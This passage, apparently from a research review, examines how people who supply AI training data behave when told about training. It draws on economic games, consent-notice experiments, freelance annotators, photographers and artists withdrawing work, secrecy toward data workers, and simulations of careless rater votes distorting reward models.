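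An experiment could separate these explanations by having participants play both games while training no AI, training one alone, or supplying 1% of an AI's training data. All participants would see the same reminder that the researchers were recording their choices. If influence matters more, people who train an AI alone should be the fairest group in both games. If the role matters more, training an AI should make responders reject more unfair offers, regardless of how many others are training it, but should do little to make dictators more generous.

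The most useful comparison for developers would be between people who supply 1% of the training data and people who are not training an AI. If the two groups behave alike, sharing the training with others cancels the effect of knowing about it, and the data would reflect how people ordinarily act. If those who supply 1% are more selfish, telling people that they are among many trainers makes the data worse than telling them nothing. Neither set of experiments made this comparison, because Treiman and colleagues did not vary how many people trained the AI and Klockmann and colleagues had no group that was not training one. Judging by how much individual dictators varied, a study would need about 170 people per group to detect a difference half as big as the one in Frankfurt.

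### What a rater might do differently

Paid raters don't usually divide money between themselves and someone else, so neither game closely resembles their work. The ultimatum experiments are most relevant to what raters think they are being asked. A rater who knows that an AI will learn from her choice may pick the answer she thinks an AI ought to give, even if she would find the other one more useful. For instance, she might reward a polite refusal that would annoy her as a user. Her votes would then be sincere but would poorly predict what people want when they are not thinking about training. Notices about training might also change who contributes data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) consider this possibility in *Opting In?*.

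The Frankfurt experiments more closely match the position of the piece-rate rater, who gains by working carelessly at other people's expense. They suggest that she would be more willing to do this if she were one of many people training an AI than if she trained it alone. If so, self-signalling predicts that she would have little need to use ignorance as an excuse. A developer could therefore fully inform all its raters and still get careless work from some of them.

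## Experiments on whether people choose to learn how their choices train AI

In the ultimatum games described above, the researchers reminded participants with every offer that they were training an AI. People who use a website or a chatbot are more likely to see a consent notice with the details behind a link. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, reported in *Opting In?*, on what people do with such notices. Most participants who could read about the training did not, and those who agreed to it without reading played much like people who had never been told about it. A separate experiment on loans gives a better idea of why people might skip information about an AI, although its participants did not train one.

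### Agreeing to train an AI without reading about it

Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people about AI training and ask for their consent. Treiman and colleagues point out that a consent notice could change the training data in three ways. People who agree may differ from people who refuse. Knowing about the training may change how people behave, as Treiman and colleagues found in 2024, or their behaviour may change only if they read what the training involves.

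In Experiment 1, participants again accepted or rejected proposed splits of money. The researchers varied whether participants could opt into AI training, and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Other participants did not know about the training. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read about the training. Those who opted in without reading about it behaved like participants who did not know about the training, while those who read about it rejected more unfair offers.

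In the earlier experiments, hearing about the training seemed to be enough to change people's choices, but those participants could not decline the information. The new result suggests that people can agree to let an AI learn from them and then give it no further thought. Those who skipped the text may also have known less than the earlier participants did. The text was about training an AI for future participants, so they may never have considered those people.

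Consent and awareness could still have had effects that cancelled out. If people who refuse to train an AI are unusually strict about fairness, those who remain would reject fewer unfair offers than average, and knowing about the training could have raised their rejections back to the average. But most people opted in, so losing those who refused would probably have changed the average only slightly.

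Experiment 2 compared brief and detailed disclosures and found similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour, which suggests that developers may not get more people's attention by changing the length of the notice. People who spend the same time on a long notice as on a short one must be skimming the long one. The part that affects their choices is probably short, perhaps no more than the fact that the AI will deal with other people.

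### Whether reading changes people or fairer people read

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only when people engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Someone who cares a lot about fairness has more reason to find out how an AI will treat others, and she might reject $2 out of $10 whether or not she reads the information. This kind of sorting occurs in ordinary ultimatum games. When responders can choose whether to find out if an offer is unfair, those who find out reject far more unfair offers than those who don't, yet the overall rejection rate is about the same as when everyone knows from the start.

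Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers behaved like people who did not know about the training, which is some evidence that sorting is not the whole explanation. If fairer people chose to read and reading had no effect, the remaining non-readers would reject fewer unfair offers than people who did not know about the training. For example, suppose that people who know nothing about the training reject 50% of unfair offers, that 30% of those who can read about it do so, and that these readers reject 70%. If reading had no effect, the non-readers would have to reject (50 − 0.3 × 70)/0.7, or about 41%, to keep the overall average at 50%.

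How strong this evidence is depends on how many people read. If only 10% did, sorting alone would lower the non-readers' rate from 50% to about 48%, a difference an experiment could easily miss. Awareness of the training might also have made non-readers slightly fairer, hiding the effect of sorting.

Because the researchers controlled who had the option to read, the design also allows a comparison that avoids the problem of sorting. It compares everyone who had the option, readers and non-readers together, with similar people who did not. If having the option affects only those who use it, then

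effect of reading on readers = (average with the option − average without it) / share who read.

For example, if 30% of people given the option to read do so, and the rejection rate is 56% with the option and 50% without it, then reading raised the readers' own rate by 6/0.3, or 20 percentage points. If both averages are 50%, reading had no effect on the rate and the readers were already fairer. Non-readers dilute the effect, so when 30% of people read, this comparison needs about 11 times as many participants as one in which everyone in the informed group reads.

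The answer matters to a developer deciding how prominently to display a notice. Suppose again that readers reject 70% of unfair offers and non-readers 50%. If reading causes the whole difference, doubling readership from 20% to 40% would raise the average rejection rate in the training data from 54% to 58%. If readers were already fairer, getting more people to read would not change the data. In either case, the records would come from two groups who behave differently, and an AI trained on all the records would learn an average that describes neither group.

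An experiment could settle the question by telling all participants that the researchers will usually, but not always, follow their choice, and then asking whether they want to read the text. Some people who asked to skip the text would be randomly assigned to see it, and some who asked for it would be randomly assigned not to. The researchers could then measure the effect of the text separately for people who wanted to read it and people who did not.

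| Explanation | Effect of the text on people who asked to read it | Effect of the text on people who asked to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers were already fairer, and reading changes nobody | None | None |
| Reading changes readers, and the others do not care | More rejections | None |
| Reading changes everyone, and the others skip it to save time or avoid discomfort | More rejections | More rejections |

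In the earlier ultimatum games, the researchers chose at random who would hear about the training, so prior differences between readers and non-readers cannot explain why those who heard rejected more unfair offers. Information about training therefore probably changes some people's choices, although the webcam picture may have contributed to the extra rejections. It is still unclear how much of the gap between readers and non-readers comes from reading.

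### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

The participants in *Opting In?* could lose only a little money if what they learned made them act more fairly. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who had a clearer reason to prefer ignorance. These participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was making real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat both equally.

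In the study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) set a target of 2,500 participants from Prolific. If the researchers drew a participant's response at random, that person's answers alone would determine what happened to the borrowers. Chan planned to leave out of the analysis anyone who failed a question about this rule.

According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, half of the participants were to receive a neutral bonus, fixed at 50 cents. The others could earn $1, but only if the loan was repaid, so they had a reason to follow the AI even if they thought it treated borrowers unfairly.

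Participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating. Some explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. For each fact, SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when that fact is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 10% with neither of two facts, 16% with an employment gap alone, 12% with the borrower's race alone, and 22% with both. Adding the gap raises the risk by 6 points alone and by 10 points when race is already included, so its contribution is the average, 8 points. Adding race raises the risk by 2 points alone and by 6 points when the gap is already included, so its contribution is 4 points. The two contributions add up to the 12-point increase, and anyone who reads the explanation learns that race raised the predicted risk.

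About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation than the others. Altiorem puts the difference in avoiding explanations at 8.8 percentage points. The Institute reports a difference of about 10 points in a version that presented the explanation as a way to check for unfairness.

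Chan also ran a version without the borrowers' race and gender. The registered plan was to replace them with whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. In this version, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when the screen described the explanation as purely financial. People paid according to repayment were therefore not avoiding explanations in general, and the effort of reading one can't account for the difference.

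Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Seeing an explanation that revealed discrimination made participants more likely to override the AI. Altiorem reports that the share shifting towards equal treatment rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not explain the shift. Someone who wanted the $1 bonus could avoid the explanation in case it made her feel obliged to override the AI.

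Indifference could also produce a similar pattern. A participant who has already decided to follow the AI for the money has no use for information about fairness, so she may skip it without any discomfort. Participants on a fixed bonus have more reason to look, because they can act on the information without losing money. If race and gender were left out, neither group could learn much about discrimination, so the difference between them would disappear under indifference too. To distinguish indifference from deliberate avoidance, Chan would need to know how many of the people who skipped the explanation would have given up their chance of a bonus after seeing it. Another test would be to charge participants a small fee to hide the explanation.

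Even if wilful ignorance caused the whole 8.8-point difference, it would explain only about a sixth of the avoidance among those paid according to repayment, since between 50% and 60% of them seem to have skipped the explanation. This is close to the share that Exley and Kessler attributed to image concerns in the classic game, a little under a quarter on average. In both experiments, about half of the people with nothing to gain from ignorance did not look either.

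In another part of the study, participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation. Under the registered plan, each dollar they took away cost them one cent. Altiorem reports that the penalties averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. Anyone who skipped the explanation to look better to others would therefore have misjudged how others would react. People might still have used not knowing as an excuse to themselves, which would fit a concern for self-image better than one for social image. But the participants setting the penalties were told that the person had chosen not to know, and observers outside an experiment would rarely have that information.

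### Skipping an explanation through faulty reasoning

People can also turn down useful information because they do not see how they could use it. Chan tested this in a second experiment that involved no conflict between fairness and pay. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) set out the plan, with a target of 1,000 people. Participants guessed whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The applicant had been out of work for two years, and an AI had labelled them high risk. Participants used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method described earlier to bid for an explanation that named the main reason for the label.

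After their first bid, participants learned from a free note that the applicant had spent the two-year gap on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed from a job. They then bid again. The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant dismissal. The high-risk label was probably wrong if the gap was the reason for it, but the note made no difference if the reason was something else.

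A simplified example shows how the explanation and the note work together. Suppose the label is equally likely to come from the employment gap or from large debts, and that without the note either reason implies a 60% chance of default. A participant without the note should guess that the applicant defaulted, whatever the reason, so the explanation doesn't improve her guess. The note lowers the chance of default to 20% if the gap was the reason and leaves it at 60% if debts were.

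- **With the note alone**, the chance of default is the average of 20% and 60%, or 40%. She should guess that the applicant repaid, and she will be right 60% of the time.
- **With the note and the explanation**, she should guess repayment if the reason was the gap and default if it was debts. She will be right 80% of the time in one case and 60% in the other, or 70% on average.

The explanation now raises her accuracy by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 10 cents when a correct guess earns a $1 bonus. Yet after reading the note, participants who hadn't seen a guide lowered their bids by 25.6%, while those who had first seen a short guide to the two cases raised theirs by 23.7%. Participants without the guide may have felt that the note had already told them what they needed to know.

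Chan calls this a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning a failure to work out in advance what one would do after each possible answer. Image concerns do not easily account for it, because the explanation would not have revealed anything about the participant. Everyone bid in the same order, so loss of interest by the second round might have contributed to the fall in bids, but it cannot be the main reason, because people who saw the guide bid in that order too and bid more. However, the guide may have hinted that a higher bid was right, in which case the increase would overstate how much people's reasoning improved.

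Chan's participants used an AI and did not train one, so neither experiment measures what people want to know about the effects of their own training data. Raters could make the same reasoning mistake, though. A rater who knows a lot about medicine might skip an explanation of how the developer uses her comparisons because she thinks her own knowledge is enough. She could learn from it whether the finished AI will advise doctors or patients, and so which parts of her knowledge matter.

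### Why most people skipped the information about training

In *Opting In?*, participants who read the text might have felt that they ought to turn down money to teach an AI fairness. Some may have skipped it out of wilful ignorance, but the sums in games like this are small. In the first of the earlier ultimatum experiments, rejecting every unfair offer would have cost a participant about 5 cents. For someone who values her time at $12 an hour, 30 seconds of reading costs 10 cents. With so little money at stake, saving time is a better financial reason to skip the text than avoiding an obligation to be fair, although people may also dislike feeling guilty over small amounts.

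In Experiment 2, shortening the disclosure did not change reading times, but this may not be strong evidence against the idea that people avoid disclosures because of the effort of reading them. If people skim, a long text takes no longer than a short one, so its length may not put them off. People who cannot see how long the text is before opening it also cannot take its length into account, and those who expect every notice about data to be long and dull may skip even a short one.

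Some evidence also suggests that people are indifferent to training itself. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, tested descriptions of 864 possible studies involving conversations with AI. People's willingness to take part depended on who could see the data, how long researchers would keep it and whether they would remove names. It did not fall when the data would be used to train a model. Similarly, most participants in *Opting In?* agreed to the training. But this evidence concerns willingness to share data, and someone willing to share theirs might still care how the trained AI treats strangers.

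The earlier ultimatum games suggest that indifference was not the only reason for skipping. When participants could not decline the information, it raised rejections of unfair offers by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations on average. If only the kind of people who choose to read had responded, their response would have to be more than twice the average, at least about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations, because they are fewer than half of participants in *Opting In?*. A brief message rarely has such a large effect, so it seems more likely that some people who skip the information would also have acted on it. However, this compares different experiments, and the webcam picture may have added to the earlier effects.

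People who would act on the information but do not read it could be saving time, failing to see why it matters, or avoiding an obligation. Treiman and colleagues' results do not show which of these reasons applies. Judging by the games with a reveal button and Chan's loan experiment, avoiding an obligation is probably the least important of the three, but it should matter more when people have more money at stake.

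### How much this says about paid raters

None of the experiments described so far measured how often paid raters of AI outputs avoid information about their work, or what they would pay to avoid feedback on it. *Opting In?* provides the most direct evidence because its participants' choices trained an AI and they could decline to learn how. But these participants were more like users, who decide whether to let a company train on their data while trying to do something else, than like paid raters, who have already agreed to supply training data and earn money by doing so.

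Most raters therefore start out like the participants who opted in without reading. They know an AI will learn from their judgements, but they may know little about what it will do. If the result carries over to raters, this general knowledge would hardly affect their ratings, and only those who read more would judge answers differently. It might not carry over to raters who spend months on the same project, since they have far more time to think about the purpose of their work than someone playing a short game.

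Employers can also pay people for the time they spend reading, whereas participants in an online study have to give up that time unpaid. A developer could give raters a two-minute page about the trained AI and pay them for the two minutes whether they read it or went straight back to other paid tasks. If most raters then read the page, they had probably been skipping it because reading meant losing pay. If many still skipped it, letting raters pay a few cents to hide the page would help to distinguish those who were avoiding it from those who were just not interested.

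## Field studies and interviews with online workers, creators and users

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far knew they were taking part in a study. Other researchers have followed people at work or on websites they already used, including freelancers who label images, photographers and artists whose pictures became training data, and people who annotate data for a living. These studies contain little direct evidence of people turning down available information. More often, people knew that someone was watching or reusing their work and changed what they did, or an employer had told them very little.

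### Labelling when an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Data annotators increasingly work with suggestions from an AI, and they may worry about how accepting them looks to others. Almog (2026, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) tested whether this worry affects their labels. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers with experience in data annotation or similar jobs through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. He advertised under a company's name and debriefed the workers only afterwards, so they had reason to treat the job as ordinary paid work.

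Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. Workers gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could keep their answer or switch. The job paid $10. Almog offered 30% of the workers a second job for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist who was told to predict each worker's accuracy at the same task.

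Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups of about 150. The first group knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The second knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The third group knew this too, and Almog also told them that he had assured the specialist of their good record on Upwork. The reassurance made no detectable difference, so he combined the second and third groups in his main analysis.

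In the Upwork experiment, how others saw a worker could affect her income. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed this motive by giving the same task to 220 people on Prolific. They earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. At the end, everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the $5. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of the AI with the average, though no money depended on the comparison.

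| | Upwork: AI use hidden | Upwork: AI use visible | Prolific: no review | Prolific: AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people followed the AI less and made more mistakes when someone would see how much they relied on it. All of these differences are statistically significant. On Upwork, a typical worker switched to the AI's answer about two fewer times over the 50 images and labelled one or two fewer images correctly. On Prolific, the lower accuracy cost participants about 13 cents each in expected bonus, a loss they accepted to look less dependent on AI to a stranger.

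The Upwork workers who knew the specialist would see their AI use took about two seconds longer over their first answers than the workers whose AI use was hidden, but their answers were no more accurate. They were also no better than chance at choosing which AI suggestions to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the hidden group's switches to the AI's suggestions, that group's gain from using the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose AI use was visible.

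A simple model explains how an expected penalty leads to errors. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below κ, the AI's chance of being right. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, her threshold falls to

κ − λ,

where λ is the penalty for each extra point of reliance divided by the reward for each extra point of accuracy. To see how workers judge each other, Almog asked some of those he had rehired to score the records of others. An extra point of accuracy raised the score by 1, and an extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected this kind of scoring would have a threshold of 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. She would reject the AI's suggestion whenever she was more than 49% sure of her own answer, although following it would be more accurate until she was 85% sure.

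### Hiding a record from employers

Almog had planned to state in workers' public Upwork feedback whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. His university's ethics committee worried that this could harm the workers, so he asked those in the second and third groups whether they wanted the information included. About 30% wanted it removed, and he left it out for everyone.

This percentage is a rough guide to how many workers disliked the disclosure. Almog had told them that a single objection would remove the information for everybody, so some who disliked it may have left it to others to object. On the other hand, workers lost nothing by objecting, and he had just reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers.

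These workers already knew roughly how often they had switched, and wanted to keep that information from other people rather than avoid it themselves. Almog's results therefore show that concern for social image can lower label quality, but they provide little evidence on whether labellers would avoid learning how good their labels are or what an AI learns from them.

The video call comes closer to a test of avoidance, because anyone who missed it would not hear how their AI use compared with the average. Of the 110 participants who expected the comparison, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, against 27 of the 110 who did not expect it. Only five of the first group and three of the second finished the task and then missed the call, so at least 37 of the 42 uncomfortable participants in the first group attended. However, participants who missed the call lost any bonus, and Almog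 had recruited only people who were willing to join one, so those who most dislike being judged probably did not sign up.

A rater who sees an AI's verdict before comparing two answers might reject it for the same reason the Upwork workers did. Almog could count the resulting mistakes with images. But preference comparisons often have no correct answer, so the developer would see only that the rater disagreed with the AI, and might mistake the disagreement for a sincere preference.

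### Photographers whose pictures became training data

Some people who learn that their work trains AI stop supplying it. This strategic disengagement is the opposite of information avoidance, because they act on what they have learned. The best evidence comes from photographers and artists. They are not strictly feedback providers, because they supply works rather than judgements, but they face a similar decision about whether to keep contributing.

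Unsplash is a website where photographers share pictures for anyone to use for free. In August 2020 it released a set of 25,000 photographs that companies could use commercially, including to train AI. It announced the release on its blog, which it summarises in a newsletter that users receive by default. Contributors were not paid and could not opt out, although they could delete their pictures or accounts.

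Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in the set with 3,754 who had suitable photographs but none in it. Unsplash had searched its database for nature pictures that its editors had featured, and had taken 25,000 of them without sorting the results. Which suitable pictures ended up in the set was therefore largely arbitrary. The researchers measured

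effect = (change in uploads by contributors in the set) − (change in uploads by the comparison group).

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general decline in the website's popularity. In the 2025 revision of their study, Peukert and colleagues estimate that inclusion reduced uploads by about one photograph a month, or 37%.

The two groups differed because someone with many suitable photographs was more likely to have one in the set. Contributors in the set had been uploading about 3.4 photographs a month, against 1.3 in the comparison group. If both groups had lost interest and cut their uploads by 30%, monthly uploads would have fallen by about 1.0 photograph in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The formula would then attribute a fall of 0.6 to the release, even if the release had no effect.

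Several checks make it unlikely that this explains the whole result. Uploads by the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 months before the release. Giving less weight to prolific contributors hardly changed the estimate. A model of proportional changes broadly confirmed it, but that model was sensitive to the most active accounts. The researchers also traced 1,084 contributors on Instagram. Those with photographs in the set cut their uploads to Unsplash but not to Instagram, so they had not just lost interest in photography.

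Peukert and colleagues did not measure who knew about the release. They infer that contributors knew, partly because those with several photographs in the set cut their uploads by 45%, compared with 22% for those with one. But the first group was already more active, so this comparison has the same weakness as the main one. If many contributors never heard about the release, those who did must have reacted more strongly than the average suggests.

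Money seems to have been one motive, since contributors who used professional equipment or advertised themselves for hire cut their uploads more than others did. The estimated effect also grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when image generators became widely known and photographers had more reason to see AI as a competitor.

Most contributors slowed down rather than leaving. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts with photographs in the set had disappeared, against 3.8% in the comparison group, a difference that was only marginally significant. Photographs in the set were slightly more likely than other suitable ones to remain on the website. Perhaps contributors saw little point in deleting a picture that AI developers could already have copied.

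### Artists on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, one of the largest online art platforms, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. It also made every artwork on the site available for AI training unless the artist opted out. It reversed this rule two days later, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting in protest.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who made crafts such as jewellery and dolls, which an image generator is less able to replace. None of them used AI in their own work. In the year or so after an image generator was launched, the digital artists published 21% fewer works than if their output had changed by the same proportion as the craft artists'. When Lin compared changes in the number of works instead, the fall was 12% and not statistically significant. The craft artists published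 slightly more after the launch, which accounts for some of the gap between the two groups.

Among the 1,467 artists whom Lin could also follow on Instagram, digital artists again published less on DeviantArt, but there was no detectable change in how much they published on Instagram. They were still making art but choosing not to put it on DeviantArt. They did not hold back their best pieces in particular, judging by the likes and comments their works received on Instagram.

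It is hard to tell what the artists were reacting to, because DeviantArt began using their work for training on the same day it launched an image generator that competed with them. Lin found no sign that AI-made pictures drew viewers away from other artists, so an immediate loss of audience is a less likely explanation. The artists could still have feared future imitation or disliked sharing the site with a generator. The Unsplash study is clearer on this point, because Unsplash did not launch a generator when it released the photographs.

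Some people in both studies did not react, though the averages do not show this. A photographer who kept uploading as before might not have heard about the release, might not have minded, or might have preferred not to check whether her pictures were in the set. Only the last would be information avoidance, and upload records cannot distinguish it from the other two.

Paid raters would probably be slower to withdraw than Unsplash contributors, because they would lose income and most of the contributors did not. A rater who objects to the AI but needs the money might put in less effort instead, which a developer would find harder to detect than a fall in uploads. If objectors do leave, the remaining data come disproportionately from people who don't mind, which could affect what a model learns.

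### Users who give feedback and contributors who would rather not

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) asked 526 ChatGPT users about its feedback features in May 2023, six months after launch. They recruited some participants through forums for AI enthusiasts and others through Prolific, where they screened people on whether they had submitted feedback, so the sample does not represent ordinary users. Three-quarters said they had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 29% said they had written a comment.

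The 152 people who had written comments most often gave contributing to AI development as their main reason, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common reason on the list. Many evidently knew that their feedback could help to develop the system, but few learned what came of it, since only 11% reported any follow-up from OpenAI. Among the 78 respondents who had not used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (35%). Those who didn't know about the features had not disengaged or avoided anything, but a count of button presses would group them with users who had chosen not to give feedback.

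People may also keep contributing against their wishes. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They use the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw her data from AI training if she had enough information and a real chance to refuse. One was a volunteer moderator of an online community whose content trains language models. She knew this and objected, but could only stop by leaving a community that mattered to her.

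The moderator's case shows how hard it can be to infer attitudes from behaviour. Photographers could post elsewhere, and their uploads show that some disliked Unsplash's decision. The moderator had no equivalent community to move to, so her continued work does not show whether she minded. She also said that her fellow moderators were not thinking about AI training.

### What employers tell data workers

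Many people paid to produce training data do not know who will use it. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of press reports, describes employers who protect trade secrets by assigning tasks, including rating chatbot replies, without naming the client, application or purpose. According to Tech Policy Press's *Data Work Is Too Secretive* (2026), platforms often identify projects only by a nickname or brief description, and workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss the work outside the platform.

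Some workers have not known that they were training AI, or that they were working for an army. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a woman contracted as a paid content moderator who did not realise that her decisions were training an AI system. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that people working for Appen, a large data work company, had unknowingly done tasks for the US military.

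Other workers know which company their work is for. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman in Nairobi who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that supplied people to train Meta's AI systems. She knew that Meta was the client, and Meta's software tracked her working day. She said that after a Swedish newspaper reported on the intimate recordings captured by Meta's smart glasses, managers searched for whoever had leaked the information and threatened them. Workers in her position might still think it unwise to ask further questions.

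Some workers also welcome the information. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an expert annotator who was helping to train a model for therapists. She knew what the model was for and was proud of the work. Her company let her decline sessions she found too distressing.

Employers may leave workers uninformed because they have no routine for telling them, as well as out of secrecy. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports interviews with 23 task designers in universities and companies, which found no standard procedure for warning workers about tasks that could harm their well-being. Designers without such a procedure may also lack one for explaining what the data are for.

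### Ignorance that employers impose and ignorance that workers choose

A rater who could learn the client's name only by breaking her contract is not avoiding that information. Many cases are less clear, because employers also affect how hard or risky it is for a worker to find out.

A former Amazon Mechanical Turk worker told Ajmani and colleagues that most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money". Participants in experiments on AI training have also skipped disclosures. Workers choose to skip the forms, but it is employers who make them long and don't pay for the time it takes to read them.

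Financial pressure makes it harder for workers to spend unpaid time reading. Researchers surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the communications workers' union CWA and the organisation TechEquity. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, notes that crowdwork platforms pay for each task only if the client approves the result. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelancer on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. If she had then rushed her ratings or skipped the guidance, the time limit would have been enough to explain it.

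The nature of a worker's ignorance can also change over time. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recounts that from late 2016 she labelled satellite and aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE, at first marking wildlife such as whales and tortoises. She enjoyed the work and saw no reason to look into the company. Several years later, the instructions asked her to mark border crossings in a desert, without naming the place or the purpose. She tried to tell herself that the labels might help people who needed food or water, but did not believe it. She stopped after a few tasks, and she and other workers then discovered that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a company with US government contracts.

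Kauffman could probably have found this out earlier, but she wasn't actively avoiding it, and nothing had suggested that the answer would be unpleasant. When something did, she gave up the income and looked. A wilfully ignorant worker would have accepted the comforting explanation and carried on. But people who investigate are much more likely to write about it than people who carry on, so her account doesn't show how many workers did each.

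An employer's secrecy might even suit workers who would prefer not to know about the client. Choosing not to look can damage a worker's self-image, but she doesn't face that choice when her employer withholds the information. She would not complain about the secrecy, and interviewers would have trouble telling her from someone who had never wondered about the client. Offering the information on an optional page with paid reading time, as suggested earlier, would help an employer tell them apart.

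Workers can reliably report what they were told, such as whether anyone named the client, but they are less reliable about how common a practice is. The claim that most workers skip consent forms, for example, is one person's estimate of what others do. Ajmani and colleagues spoke to only 12 people, recruited through researchers' groups, moderators' forums and advocacy mailing lists, and journalists tend to look for people with a grievance.

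Self-reports are weakest as evidence of motives. Wanting to contribute to AI development is a flattering reason for giving feedback, and lack of time is a respectable reason for skipping a form. A rater who left a page unopened because she dreaded its contents may be unwilling to admit it or, if self-signalling theories are right, may not remember that as her reason. Some people admit such motives soon after a specific choice, as the participants who played dictator in Heidelberg did when they explained their bids. An interviewer could therefore learn more by asking a rater about a particular page that platform records show she left unopened that day than by asking whether she generally likes to know how her work is used.

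## What audits and simulations show about the reliability of preference data

Interviews and upload records show that some people hold back, but not how this affects the AI. Researchers have studied that effect through audits and simulations. In audits, they search existing data for signs of unreliable judgement or ask people to judge the same thing twice. In simulations, they deliberately corrupt some of the labels and measure what changes. The results suggest that a moderate amount of random clicking does limited harm, but that raters who all take the same shortcut can teach a reward model to prefer the worse answer.

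### How careless votes change the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that is better by 1 should win 73% of comparisons. If 30% of votes are random clicks, it wins only

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.66,

or 66%, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.67. The better answer still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, because no answer can now win more than 85% of the time. A true gap of 3, for example, falls to about 1.5. The developer would also need more than twice as many votes to be equally sure which of the original two answers is better.

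A shortcut does more damage. Suppose that 30% of votes come from people who pick the longer answer without reading either one. A shorter answer that is better by 0.5 should win 62% of comparisons. But it gets none of these people's votes, so it wins only 0.7 × 0.62, or about 44%. The reward model would learn that the longer answer is better by about 0.26, and collecting more votes like these would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The shorter answer would have to be better by more than 0.92 to win most comparisons.

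Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a formula that covers both cases:

observed preference = p₀ + fδ.

p₀ is how often raters would normally prefer an answer, f is the share of votes that are distorted, and δ is how far the preference rate among those distorted votes differs from p₀. Random clicks always move the result towards 50%, so they can weaken a majority but never reverse it. When raters use the shortcut, δ favours the longer answer even if it is worse.

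Training can then magnify a small distortion. Developers usually penalise an AI for moving far from its starting behaviour, and a weaker penalty lets it move further towards high-scoring answers. If λ is the strength of the penalty and the distortion adds Δr to one answer's score lead over another, the odds of the AI giving that answer instead of the other rise by a factor of e^(Δr/λ). In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, distorted votes raise the preference for an answer from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its lead. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple. They are concerned that distressing work may change what raters prefer, but they have no data from raters, so the formula shows what could happen, not how often it does.

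Pooled votes can also mislead when nobody is careless. In the earlier hypothetical case, people who read about AI training reject 70% of unfair offers and the others reject 50%. If 30% of people read about it, the pooled rate is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50, or 56%, which describes neither group. The pooled rate would also be 56% if everyone rejected 70% of unfair offers when paying attention but made 70% of their choices by tossing a coin. A developer with only the pooled choices could not tell whether people disagreed or were inattentive.

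### Whether these cases are realistic

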